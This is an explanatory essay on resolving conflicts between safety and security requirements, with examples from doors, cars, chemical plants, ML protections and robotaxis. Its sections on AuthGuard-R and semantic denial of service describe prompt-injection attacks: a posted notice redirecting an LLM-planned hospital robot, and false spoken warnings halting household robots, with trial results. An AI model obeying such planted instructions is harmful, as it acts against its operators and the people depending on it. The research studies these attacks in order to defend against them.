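- If nobody has authenticated, the emergency door locks.

Both requirements mention the lock signal, so the software flags them. Sharing a signal does not prove that two requirements conflict, because they may always set it to the same value. A logic solver therefore searches for a situation in which they contradict each other, and finds that they do if there is a fire while nobody has authenticated. Nigam and colleagues then change the security requirement so that the door locks only if nobody has authenticated and there is no fire. The solver confirms that this removes the contradiction.

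The new requirement is consistent, but it puts safety entirely ahead of security, and an intruder can still set off the fire alarm and walk in. The solver has no data on how often fires and false alarms happen, so it cannot determine whether the fix is a good one. Kolb and colleagues ran into a related problem when they modelled the door in Event-B, a method for building a design step by step while proving that it obeys stated rules. Their rules for fire and burglary were compatible only if they assumed that the two never happen at the same time. They call this assumption unrealistic, and an engineer who accepted it to complete a proof would be hiding the conflict.

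Looking for shared signals also misses some conflicts. Encrypting a message delays it without changing its meaning, and Nigam and colleagues leave timing conflicts to future work. The search would also find no match if two teams used different names for the same lock.

Nigam and colleagues illustrate another technique with an airbag that fires only if the crash sensor and the gyroscope both indicate a crash. An attacker has to fake both signals to trigger it but only has to block one to stop it. Any further check that makes the airbag harder to trigger could also stop it from firing in a real crash. Nigam and colleagues therefore want safety engineers to review every countermeasure against "triggering" for its effect on "stopping".

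They also rate an unwanted firing as the worse of the two hazards, because a seat belt may still protect a passenger whose airbag fails to fire, while a child sitting in a parked car has no such protection. They compare only the consequences, though. Crashes are much more common than attacks on airbags, so a carmaker that also considered likelihood might reach the opposite conclusion.

### Matrices for two teams

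Sabaliauskaite and colleagues rely more on people than on software. Their method for carmakers, TOMSAC, has the development, safety and security teams meet at seven synchronisation points. At the first three, while the vehicle is still a concept, the teams agree on:

1. their roles and the regulations they will follow
2. the safety and security goals
3. the requirements and the measures that will meet them

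The other four come during product development, when the teams agree on:

4. the system-level requirements and mechanisms
5. the hardware and software requirements
6. the detailed design
7. the requirements for production, operation and decommissioning

At most of these points the teams fill in matrices, 26 in total. Four of them, MR1 to MR4, show how the method finds conflicts. Each row is a requirement and each column is a measure. An O means that the measure contributes to satisfying the requirement, a C that the requirement cannot hold without the measure, and an X that the measure may violate the requirement. The teams take the matrices in order:

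1. The safety team checks its own measures against its own requirements (MR1).
2. The security team does the same for its measures and requirements (MR2).
3. The security team hands over its list of measures, and the safety team checks them against the safety requirements (MR3).
4. The safety team hands over its list, and the security team checks those measures against the security requirements (MR4).
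5. The teams meet to discuss MR3 and MR4 and agree on a final set of measures.

Each team therefore judges the other's measures by the requirements it knows best. A security engineer may not know how quickly a brake must respond, and a safety engineer may not see that a maintenance port gives an attacker a way in.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues apply the method to a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together. A person drives the lead vehicle, which radios instructions about speed and distance to the others. The table below shows a small part of the four matrices, with illustrative entries.

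| Requirement | Backup radio link (safety measure) | Encrypted and authenticated messages (security measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: followers brake promptly when the leader does | O (MR1) | X (MR3) |
| Safety: followers obey only genuine instructions | (blank, MR1) | C (MR3) |
| Security: outsiders cannot reach the vehicles' control units | X (MR4) | O (MR2) |

The safety team gives the security measure both a C and an X. Safety depends on authentication because a forged instruction could make the vehicles collide, but encryption takes time and could delay a vehicle's safety systems. If the team had written a single requirement that "followers brake correctly", one cell would have needed both marks. Splitting the requirement shows that the conflict is only about delay.

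When the teams find an X, they look for alternatives and compare them in a table from the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework (CRAF), which Asplund and colleagues published in 2019. CRAF starts from a fixed mapping between the safety and security properties of data. Two other tables cover security measures that may harm safety and safety measures that may harm security.

For the platoon, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues suggest using hardware with enough processing power or lighter encryption. They also suggest sending safety-critical data immediately and keeping the more thorough security measures for other data. The last proposal removes the delay where it matters most, but it gives the weakest protection to the messages an attacker would most want to forge.

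Before weakening the encryption, the teams should measure the delay. If two vehicles travelling at 90 km/h brake equally hard and encryption makes the follower react a tenth of a second later, it stops 2.5 metres closer to the leader. If encryption takes one millisecond, the difference is 2.5 centimetres, and there is hardly a conflict. An X in a matrix means only that a measure may violate a requirement. The method allows teams to replace an O with a figure for how effective a measure is, and replacing an X with a figure for the harm would be at least as useful.

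Sabaliauskaite and colleagues use the platoon to illustrate how to apply their method, which they have built into a spreadsheet. The example doesn't show whether the matrices help teams make better decisions or find conflicts they would otherwise have missed.

### Conflicts between protections in one model

Developers can sometimes measure a conflict between two protections by training a machine-learning model with each one separately and then with both. Szyller and Asokan (2022) did this for pairs of security and privacy protections in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. None of their pairs directly sets safety against security, but one of the protections, adversarial training, is also a safety measure in systems where a manipulated input could cause an accident.

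They count two protections as conflicting if combining them reduces the model's ordinary accuracy, or either protection's effectiveness on its own measure, by more than a chosen amount compared with using each alone. For example, they allow ordinary accuracy and accuracy on manipulated inputs to fall by up to 10 percentage points each, and recognition of a watermark by up to 30.

Three of the protections help owners prove that somebody copied their model or data. A watermark is a small set of odd training examples with labels that only the owner knows, so a model that reproduces those labels is probably a copy. Radioactive data are training images with slight changes that leave a detectable trace in any model trained on them. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model separates the classes the way a model trained on the owner's private data would.

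Szyller and Asokan combined each of these with adversarial training and with differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. They trained more than 1,000 models on three sets of small images.

| Combination | Result | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Recognition of the watermark fell from 97–99% to 12–36% | Yes |
| Watermark and adversarial training | The watermark survived, but accuracy on manipulated inputs fell by 7, 18 and 17 points on the three datasets | Yes, on two datasets |
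| Radioactive data and private training | The trace became weaker but remained detectable | No |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | The trace almost disappeared | Yes |
| Dataset inference and either kind of training | The test still worked | No |

How the methods work explains some of these results. A model has to memorise a few unusual examples to carry a watermark, but private training caps the influence of each example and adds noise to prevent such memorisation. Radioactive data rely on changes that resemble adversarial ones, and adversarial training replaces all the training images with manipulated versions.

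A combination without a conflict may still not be worth using. Dataset inference passed both tests, but Szyller and Asokan found that it can wrongly accuse someone who trained a model independently on similar data. Private training and radioactive data counted as compatible on the hardest dataset, where private training alone reduced accuracy from 92% to 38% and the combination lowered it only slightly further, to 35%. Szyller and Asokan attribute the low accuracy partly to the network they chose.

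Whether a loss counts as a conflict also depends on the threshold. The 7-point loss in the table does not count under a 10-point limit but would under a 5-point limit. Acceptable thresholds depend on the application. A developer has to decide how much loss to accept before running the tests, or they will be tempted to choose a limit that the finished model happens to meet.

Szyller and Asokan then tried to remove the conflicts. Relaxing one protection did not help the other enough to be worthwhile. Training the watermark separately, without the privacy restrictions, restored it to 97% and 99% on two datasets but only to 67% on the third. This separate training also raised doubts about whether the whole model still had its privacy guarantee. The same approach did little for the two conflicts with adversarial training.

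Testing protections in pairs can miss conflicts that appear only when three operate together. Ten protections form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and Szyller and Asokan warn of a "combinatorial explosion". A company can probably test only the combinations it intends to use.

### Comparing the options

Once a team has found a conflict, it still has to decide how to resolve it. Suppose a company keeps chemicals in a locked store whose door has an emergency release for rescuers. The numbers that follow are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

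The company could require a password for the release. If there are two emergencies a year, the login fails in 5% of them, and each failure causes 50 units of harm on average, the password causes 2 × 0.05 × 50 = 5 units of harm a year. Without a password, a thief could use the release to get in. If each abuse causes 25 units of harm and there are *r* abuses a year, the open release causes 25*r* units a year. Assuming that the password stops every thief, the two designs cause equal harm when 25*r* = 5, so *r* = 0.2, or one abuse every five years. If abuse would be more frequent than that, the company should require the password.

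The company can count past emergencies and hold drills to see how often the login fails. If its estimate of login failures is wrong by a factor of two, the break-even moves only to 0.1 or 0.4. Estimates of *r* could differ far more. One abuse a century would mean a loss of 0.25 units a year, and one abuse a year would mean a loss of 25, so the open release could lead to a twentieth of the password's losses or five times as much.

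The decision depends on how often thieves would use an open release, but nobody can measure that rate, and records do little to narrow its range. If the store has always had a password, its records cannot show the rate. If the release has always been open and nobody has abused it, the company would need 15 years of records to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2 a year. That calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for attacks.

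The company may do better by considering more options. The table assumes 0.4 attempted abuses a year.

| Option | Fails in an emergency | Abuse stopped | Safety harm a year | Security harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Badge | 1% | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| Password | 5% | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Password and a second person's approval | 12% | 100% | 12 | 0 |

Under a strict ranking with safety first, the company chooses to have no check, because that is the only option with zero safety harm. It accepts ten units of security harm to avoid the single unit of safety harm that comes with the badge. If security ranks first, the plain password and the password with approval tie at zero security harm, and the company chooses the plain password because it is safer. Strict rankings are easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but they ignore how much harm a small gain on one side causes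 on the other.

A weighted sum takes that harm into account. The company multiplies safety harm by a weight *w*, adds security harm and chooses the design with the lowest total. The badge scores *w* + 3, no check scores 10 and the password scores 5*w*, so the badge has the lowest total if *w* is between 0.75 and 7. Someone who counts a unit of safety harm the same as a unit of security harm would choose the same design as someone who counts it five times as much.

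Setting the weight is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. The company bears most of the loss from a theft, while the rescuers and the person they are trying to reach bear the harm from a failed login. A company that sets the weight alone may therefore undervalue harm to other people. The same concern applies to an AI developer weighing theft of its own model against injuries to its customers' users.

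Before agreeing on a weight, the company can discard every option that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. Engineers call the remaining options undominated, or Pareto-efficient. Here the company can discard only the password with approval, because the plain password is safer and equally secure, whatever the rate of abuse. Someone still has to choose among the other three options.

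Adding the badge also makes the decision less sensitive to *r*. With equal weights, the badge is the best option for any rate of abuse between about 0.06 and 0.53 a year, or one abuse every 17 years to one every two years. The company no longer needs to know whether the true rate is 0.1 or 0.4, which lie on opposite sides of the original break-even rate. A team that cannot measure an attack rate should look for an option that works reasonably well over a wide range of rates.

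### Cyber LOPA

Engineers in the process industries already compare risks numerically with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, multiply each frequency by the probability that every protective layer fails, and compare the total with a target. If the total is too high, they add a safety system reliable enough to bring it down to the target.

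Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, add attacks to this calculation. Their example is a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. They assume that the control system fails once in ten years, the containment wall around the reactor fails once in 100 overflows, and operators fail to step in one time in ten. This cause alone would then lead to one accident in 10,000 years, while the target is one in a million years. When the other causes are included, ordinary LOPA requires a safety system that reduces the risk by a factor of 113, so it may fail at most once in 113 emergencies.

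Ordinary LOPA treats the control system and the safety system as independent. But the two often exchange data over a network, so an attacker can enter one through the other. Tantawy and colleagues therefore add two probabilities. One, *d*, is the chance that an attacker disables the safety system directly, and the other, *v*, is the chance that an attacker who already controls the control system disables the safety system through it. If *p* is the chance that the safety system fails physically when needed, their condition for the reactor is:

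*p* ≤ [1 − 148.68*d* − 7.6*v*(1 − *d*)] / [117(1 − *d*) − 7.6*v*(1 − *d*)]

The 1 at the start of the top line stands for the whole accident target, and the next two terms are the parts that attacks use up. The remainder limits physical failures. If both attack probabilities are zero, the safety system is allowed to fail once in 117 emergencies, which is close to the ordinary result. As *d* rises, the requirement becomes much stricter. The table uses the formula with *v* at 4.26%, the value in their initial design.

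| Chance of a successful direct attack (*d*) | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 220 |
| 0.2% | about 310 |
| 0.3% | about 500 |
| 0.4% | about 1,400 |
| 0.5% | none is high enough |

At 0.5%, attacks alone exceed the target, so even a safety system that never broke down would not meet it.

The formula can also help decide whether a security control is worth the risk of blocking a shutdown. Suppose that a check on incoming messages would cut *d* from 0.3% to 0.1% but would sometimes reject a genuine shutdown signal. The permitted chance of physical failure would rise from about 0.20% to about 0.45%, so the check is worth adding if it blocks fewer than about 0.25% of genuine shutdowns. An engineer who wants an exception to the rule on essential functions could use this calculation in the risk assessment, provided that an attacker could not make the check fail during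 an emergency.

Tantawy and colleagues apply the process to a design, using assumed results. They start with *d* at 0.3% and a safety system with a factor of 500. The detailed design has a better factor, 600, and a more secure link between the two systems, but *d* has risen to 0.4%. The formula now requires a factor of about 650 (they print 643, but their figures give the higher number), so the design fails. They end with a system that reaches 650, which leaves no margin for error in the attack estimates.

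Those estimates are the weakest part. The team based them on its own attempts to break into the test system and on a public database of known software flaws, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. For attacks by insiders, a company can at least count how many employees have access and how long they work, but Tantawy and colleagues consider it impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders will attack. They advise designers to stay well away from the region where a small change in *d* causes a large change in the requirement. The badge at the chemical store is preferable for the same reason.

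Cyber LOPA measures accidental failures and attacks on a single scale, accidents per year, so it does not need to weight safety against security. This works because it counts only attacks that lead to a physical accident. It leaves out harms such as a stolen model or a leaked medical record, and a team that wanted to include them would still have to choose a weight.

### Methods and practice

Most published methods for engineering safety and security together do not address how to resolve conflicts between them. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, this was true of 49 of the 68 methods that Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos reviewed in 2020. Only 20 of the 68 drew on relevant standards, and 41 had no supporting software. A year later, Kolb and colleagues examined fourteen methods and found no new measure of trade-offs, so a developer who wanted to weigh a conflict had little to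 choose from.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also describe a 2018 survey of European automotive organisations by Huber and colleagues. The organisations generally understood how safety and security differ, but most did not actively consider how the two sets of requirements depend on each other. Respondents reported problems with complexity, tracing requirements through a project, managing changes and finding resources. Huber and colleagues called their survey exploratory, so it is better evidence that the problem existed than of how widespread it was.

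Both surveys predate ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard published in August 2021. It requires carmakers to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and to set up communication with them. The vehicle safety standard, ISO 26262, has a matching requirement. Carmakers may therefore find more conflicts than they did in 2018, but teams can communicate regularly and still have no agreed way to choose between conflicting requirements.

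Weighing also gives developers more freedom than a fixed rule does to reach the answer they want. In the chemical store example, a manager who finds the password a nuisance can assume 0.1 abuses a year, and one who fears theft can assume 0.5. Supporters of weighing can answer that a written record exposes such choices, but only if it is detailed enough. It should list the rejected options as well as the chosen one, give the source of each estimate, and identify who would suffer each kind of harm.

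The record should also include the break-even. Suppose the company removes the password because it expects fewer abuses than the break-even of 0.2 a year. If thieves then use the release twice in a year, a reviewer can see that the decision needs another look. Without the break-even, the reviewer would have to reconstruct the original argument first.

Weighing risks takes time, so the team has to do it during design. A lock cannot compare probabilities during a fire, and a nurse or a firefighter should not have to. The team's decision becomes a fixed rule for that lock, so the choice is between one general ranking for all systems and many specific rules that somebody has to justify and keep up to date. A large carmaker can probably afford to maintain specific rules, while a small company with one engineer may be better off with a good default ranking.

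Often no single company can weigh the risks, because the conflicting measures come from different suppliers. Szyller and Asokan describe a developer who buys radioactive data from one firm and trains a model on another firm's platform, which embeds a watermark. If the developer also uses adversarial training to protect the model from manipulated inputs, that training conflicts with both the radioactive data and the watermark. The developer may not know that either is there, so Szyller and Asokan want suppliers to state in advance which training methods their products do not work with.

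## The case for redesigning the system so that both requirements hold

The chemical store had to choose between no check, a badge and a password because rescuers and thieves would use the same release. People who favour redesign would change that first, because they think most conflicts arise when one mechanism serves two purposes and disappear once each purpose has its own. On the factory robot, for example, anyone can stop the arm with the wired button, but only an operator who has logged in can restart it.

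Separating the purposes works only if the designer can find a difference between what safety must allow and what security must prevent. For the robot, the difference is between stopping the arm and controlling it, because stopping it gives an attacker much less. For a lock that lets people out but not in, the difference is which side of the door they are on. The difference can also be timing, as when a robot checks its model file only while the arm is still.

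### Adding a layer on the losing side

Menon and Vidalis (2021) offer one in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*. They list twenty areas, from requirements through to maintenance and risk assessment, in which the usual practices of safety and security engineers tend to clash. An entry tells developers where to look and does not mean that a particular system has the conflict. Three of the entries are:

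- **Patching.** Security engineers want to install a fix as soon as a flaw becomes known. Safety engineers have to revalidate a safety-critical system after any change, as rigorously as its criticality demands.
- **Timing.** An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a chip takes to encrypt something, so security engineers may add a random delay. Safety engineers need to know the longest time a computation can take, and random delays make that harder to establish.
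- **Monitoring with AI.** Security guidance for critical infrastructure recommends monitoring tools that rely on AI, but existing safety standards do not recommend AI for the most critical systems.

Menon and Vidalis propose settling such a conflict in favour of one requirement, then adding a layer of protection for the other to cover the weakness this leaves. They base this on defence in depth, the practice of overlapping protections so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Practitioners in both fields already use it and accept that no system is completely safe or completely secure. The rationale is sensible, but the paper does not test the method and leaves a case study to future work.

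The method can be applied to patching. Suppose revalidation takes 60 days, and on each day there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker exploits the flaw. If the company puts safety first and waits, the chance of an attack is about 6%. Adding a security layer, such as a filter in front of the system that blocks 90% of attempts to use the flaw, cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If the company patches immediately instead, it can add a safety layer, such as running the machine slowly, with a person watching, until revalidation is complete.

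Preventing timing attacks may not require an extra layer of protection. Suppose an answer is due within 10 milliseconds and the computation never takes more than 6. Adding a random delay of up to 3 milliseconds keeps the worst case at 9, but an attacker who times enough runs can average out the randomness. If the chip instead holds every answer until exactly 9 milliseconds have passed, an attacker learns nothing about the key from the response time, and the safety engineers have a fixed response time to work with. However, every answer then takes as long as the worst case, and an attacker may still learn something from the chip's power use.

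For monitoring, the company can give the AI tool a copy of the network traffic and no way to send commands. The tool then stays outside the safety function, and its mistakes only waste an analyst's time. However, an attack continues until a person responds.

The added layer must not bring the conflict back. If a company lets a fire alarm release a door and then adds a second lock to keep out intruders who set off the alarm, the second lock traps people again. A camera or a siren on the door would discourage the intruder without stopping anybody from leaving.

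### A gate for robots directed by language models

Some robots now use a large language model as a planner to turn spoken or written requests into a series of actions. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) consider a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103, and the planner changes the destination. The new route involves no collision or excessive speed, so it would pass a safety check, although nobody authorised delivery to Station 103.

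AuthGuard-R is a program that sits between the planner and the robot's controls. It works as follows:

1. The operator's request becomes a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, areas, limits and expiry time. The operator confirms it, and software attaches a digital signature.
2. The planner proposes an action. Software converts it to a standard form and labels the source of each value, such as the operator, the camera or overheard speech.
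3. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the mission is still current and belongs to this robot, and that the action falls within it. Risky actions may need further approvals.
4. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.
5. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

Only a newly signed mission can change the destination, so the notice cannot. But this strictness could be dangerous. If the gate loses its clock or its record of current missions, it refuses ordinary actions, and a robot pressing on somebody would need permission to let go.

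Chepuri and Srivastava therefore separate emergency actions from ordinary ones. The gate fails closed for the mission, but a separate policy can authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, under narrow conditions. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. They also warn against letting the controller carry out the planner's raw commands when the gate crashes, since an attacker could then gain control by crashing the gate.

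They tested the ordinary part of the design, first on eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones that they had written. The safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorised actions through. The two gates together refused all eleven and accepted the seven legitimate ones. They then tried to mislead two real planners, using either fixed messages or messages that a second model revised after each attempt.

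| Planner | Messages | Trials in which the planner proposed an unauthorised action | Refused by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate refused all 109 unauthorised actions, no matter how easily the planner was misled. This is good evidence that the program enforces the missions it receives. The evidence that it is useful is weaker, because the gate was tested on only seven legitimate actions. It accepted all seven, but a sample that small is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 35% for such actions.

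The emergency part, which resolves the conflict between safety and security, has much less support. Chepuri and Srivastava report no trial in which the gate failed while somebody needed the robot to stop, and their proofs do not cover emergency behaviour. They have not yet run the system in a simulator or on a physical robot. In one early run, the gate let a robot return to base when it should not have, because the mission lacked the intended condition that the robot's battery be low. Once they added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

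### Stops that do not pass through the model

When a robot decides whether to obey a shouted warning, real warnings and false ones can reach it through the same channel. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot whose language model received a picture of the scene and a transcript of nearby speech. They added false warnings of a few words, such as a command to stop or a report of an overheating motor. With no defence, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 68% of trials, averaged over four models.

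Steinberg and Gal then tried instructing the models how to treat what they heard. Telling them to regard all audio as unreliable cut the average to 12%, but each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard alerts. One model, Qwen3-VL, mostly stopped freezing but kept acknowledging the false warnings instead, so the attack still disrupted 98% of trials. Better wording alone cannot fix this if the false warning and the real one use the same words. Steinberg and Gal recommend protections outside the language model, such as checking the speaker's voice before transcription or installing hardware interlocks, but they did not test any.

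Machine builders have used such protections for decades. In an ordinary emergency stop circuit, current flows while the machine runs. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and removes power from the motor. A cut wire has the same effect, so the circuit is fail-safe. IEC (2026) covers push buttons and trip wires, which a worker can pull from anywhere along a conveyor belt. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), a standard for machines' electrical equipment, includes requirements for emergency stops and for "safe torque off", a function that prevents a motor from producing turning force.

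None of these devices has to understand a sentence or recognise a person, so misleading the model, however completely, does not let an attacker keep the circuit from stopping the robot. The security team can therefore restrict the model's other inputs as tightly as it likes, since nobody relies on them to stop the robot.

A stop circuit works only if someone within reach can trigger it, so it would not protect a person who has fainted alone in the robot's path. Removing the motor's force can also let a raised load fall unless a brake holds it. Designers still need sensors to detect the person and mechanical engineering to hold the load.

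### New faults and new targets

Every added layer costs money and can fail. Nigam and colleagues note that a security measure may add delay or a new single point of failure, so their process sends each one back to the safety engineers for another review. Wrongful refusals also add up when every layer has to approve a command. If five independent checks each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate commands, together they refuse almost 5%. Supporters of redesign can reply that a wired stop button adds no check to the stopping path. This is a good reason to prefer separate mechanisms to longer chains of approval, but the extra hardware still costs money.

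The separate emergency path can itself become a target. On American freight trains, a device on the last car reports the state of the rear to the locomotive by radio and can receive commands to apply the brakes there, according to SecurityWeek. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a 2025 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, only a checksum protects the radio messages, so somebody with a programmable radio could send false brake commands and cause a sudden stop or brake failure. CISA knew of no such attack and noted that the flaw cannot be exploited remotely.

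In August 2023, attackers in Poland misused a similar path, sending unauthorised radio signals that stopped 20 freight and passenger trains, according to Gizmodo's *Poland's Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*. Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways* cites Wired's finding that the stop command is easy to imitate.

Defenders of separation answer that an emergency path should be able to do very little, so that misuse can affect only availability. The Polish case fits this argument fairly well. The problem was reportedly resolved within hours, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Securing Trains from Cyber Threats* records the railway's claim that the attack could not have hurt anyone, though the railway had an interest in saying so. The argument is weaker for the American device, because CISA warns that an attack on it could cause brake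 failure.

Authentication is a better solution for the American device. The locomotive and the rear unit belong to the same train, so they could share a secret key before departure, and the key would not block a stranger trying to help. A command meant to stop every train in range is harder to protect because every radio would need the key, and a thief could get it by stealing any one of them.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

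Separating emergency actions also raises the same conflict over what counts as an emergency. A robot allowed to stop only when its own sensors detect danger will ignore a visitor shouting that a shelf is about to fall, but if it can stop whenever it hears a warning, anyone with a loudspeaker can halt it. Requiring more spoken confirmation would not solve this. Steinberg and Gal found that several different false warnings usually worked better than one warning repeated, probably because the model treated them as independent evidence.

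The best reply is to let the conditions vary with what an attacker could gain. For the four emergency actions that Chepuri and Srivastava name, a designer might choose conditions like these:

| Action | What a false trigger gives an attacker | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person for help | A wasted visit | None |
| Stop | A halted robot | Anyone at the robot presses the button |
| Release force | A dropped load | The robot's force sensor reads above a limit |
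| Return to a safe position | A robot and its cargo in a known place | The battery sensor reads low |

This narrows the disagreement, because most people would accept a loose condition for stopping even if they disagree about the conditions for other actions. For each action, engineers still have to weigh the risk of missing an emergency against the risk of responding to a false one, and the low-battery mistake shows how easily they can leave out a condition. People disagree even about stopping some systems, since a patient may depend on the machine.

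Redesign is hardest when safety requires disclosing the same information that security requires withholding. A confidence score that alerts a nurse to check a diagnosis gives the same information to someone copying the model. Designers can try to keep the benefit of the information while limiting who receives it. For example, software can look for misuse in customers' prompts without staff reading them, or auditors can examine a model only in a secure environment. Such arrangements may work, but designers have to judge each one by how much it still reveals.

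Redesign also takes time, particularly for equipment already in use. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new devices and protocols to replace the rear-of-train units. In the meantime, CISA recommends measures such as firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, but these would do little against a forged radio message. For now, railways must either keep a rear brake that strangers may be able to operate or run trains without one.

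## What a system should do when one of its safeguards fails

When a driverless car's camera fails or a chatbot's filter crashes, the system has to respond within seconds, so its designers must choose the response in advance. They have three basic options. The system can continue without the safeguard, which for an access check is called failing open. It can stop, as a robot arm does when its motor loses power. Or it can lock, meaning it keeps running but refuses any new command or request that the safeguard would have checked. For an access check, this is called failing closed.

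Each response can hurt somebody.

| Failed safeguard | Continue | Stop | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector in a car on a motorway | The car may hit something | Another vehicle may hit the car | Nobody can send the car a new route to get it out of the way |
| Dose-limit check in a hospital assistant | A nurse may see a dangerous dose | The nurse also loses the allergy warnings | The nurse can read old answers but cannot ask about a new patient |
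| Misuse filter on a chatbot | Somebody may get instructions for a poison | Every user loses the service in mid-conversation | Nobody can send a new message, including a person in crisis |

For a simple machine, an engineer can often find one response that is nearly always safe. A bench saw, for example, is safest with its blade stopped, wherever it is. Many ML-enabled systems have no such response because their designers do not control the surroundings. A car can stop safely in a car park, but stopping in a tunnel may cause a crash.

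The system can't begin any of the three responses until it detects the failure. The program around a filter can detect that the filter has crashed or missed a deadline, but not that it has become inaccurate.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue its trip, it falls back to a state called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), the vehicle typically slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

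Slowing or stopping a vehicle is meant to make it less likely to hit anything. Tandon and colleagues object that this assumes the surrounding traffic can cope with a stationary car, and they collected public reports of cases where it could not. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. In Austin in 2024, cars that had pulled over because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These reports come from news stories, court papers and official hearings. They are good evidence that stopping can do harm, but they cannot show how that harm compares with the crashes that stopping prevents.

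A rule that cars must always clear the lane would also be dangerous. In a case from the same collection, an autonomous vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit along the road.

The manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition therefore needs its own analysis. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remote driving, argues that a manoeuvre counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle has taken its surroundings into account. Almost anything a car does, including braking blindly, may end in a minimal risk condition. A 2024 ISO standard, which *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites, covers two of the simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane, both of which can leave the car standing in traffic.

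In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, wants SAE to add a minimum standard for the final state to the definition, a change Smith has pushed for over the past four years. The standard would also affect how regulators and the public classify a car. Unlike a level 3 car, a level 4 car needs no human to take over when something goes wrong. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not.

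### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published its account three days later.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their plan before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the backlog added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

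SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's summary of a public hearing on 2 March, gives a harsher account. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative had told state regulators in January that stalled cars obstructed responders in a "small number of instances". The three reported cases fit that description, but a 40-minute ambulance delay may be fatal.

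The figure of 1,500 may count stops rather than cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. With 7,000 crossings, that is about one long stop for every four or five, although some stops may have happened away from dark signals. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

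Waymo's confirmation check still worked, but the company ran out of people to answer it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company has 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Queues of this kind grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. If 20 remote workers each handle one request a minute, hardly any car waits when ten requests arrive a minute. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the remote workers could not have helped at all.

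### Caution in one car and in a fleet

When one car stops at a dark junction, other drivers can usually go round it. The case for stopping depends on this, so it weakens when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason.

Suppose an ambulance has to pass ten junctions, and each has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car. The ambulance has about a 1% chance of being blocked at least once. If a power cut raises the chance at each junction to 10%, the overall chance rises to about 65%, even though each car makes the same cautious decision it would make on an ordinary day.

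Stalled cars can also trap one another. In pictures from San Francisco, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and points out that someone may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. That is difficult if the company's systems treat every car as independent.

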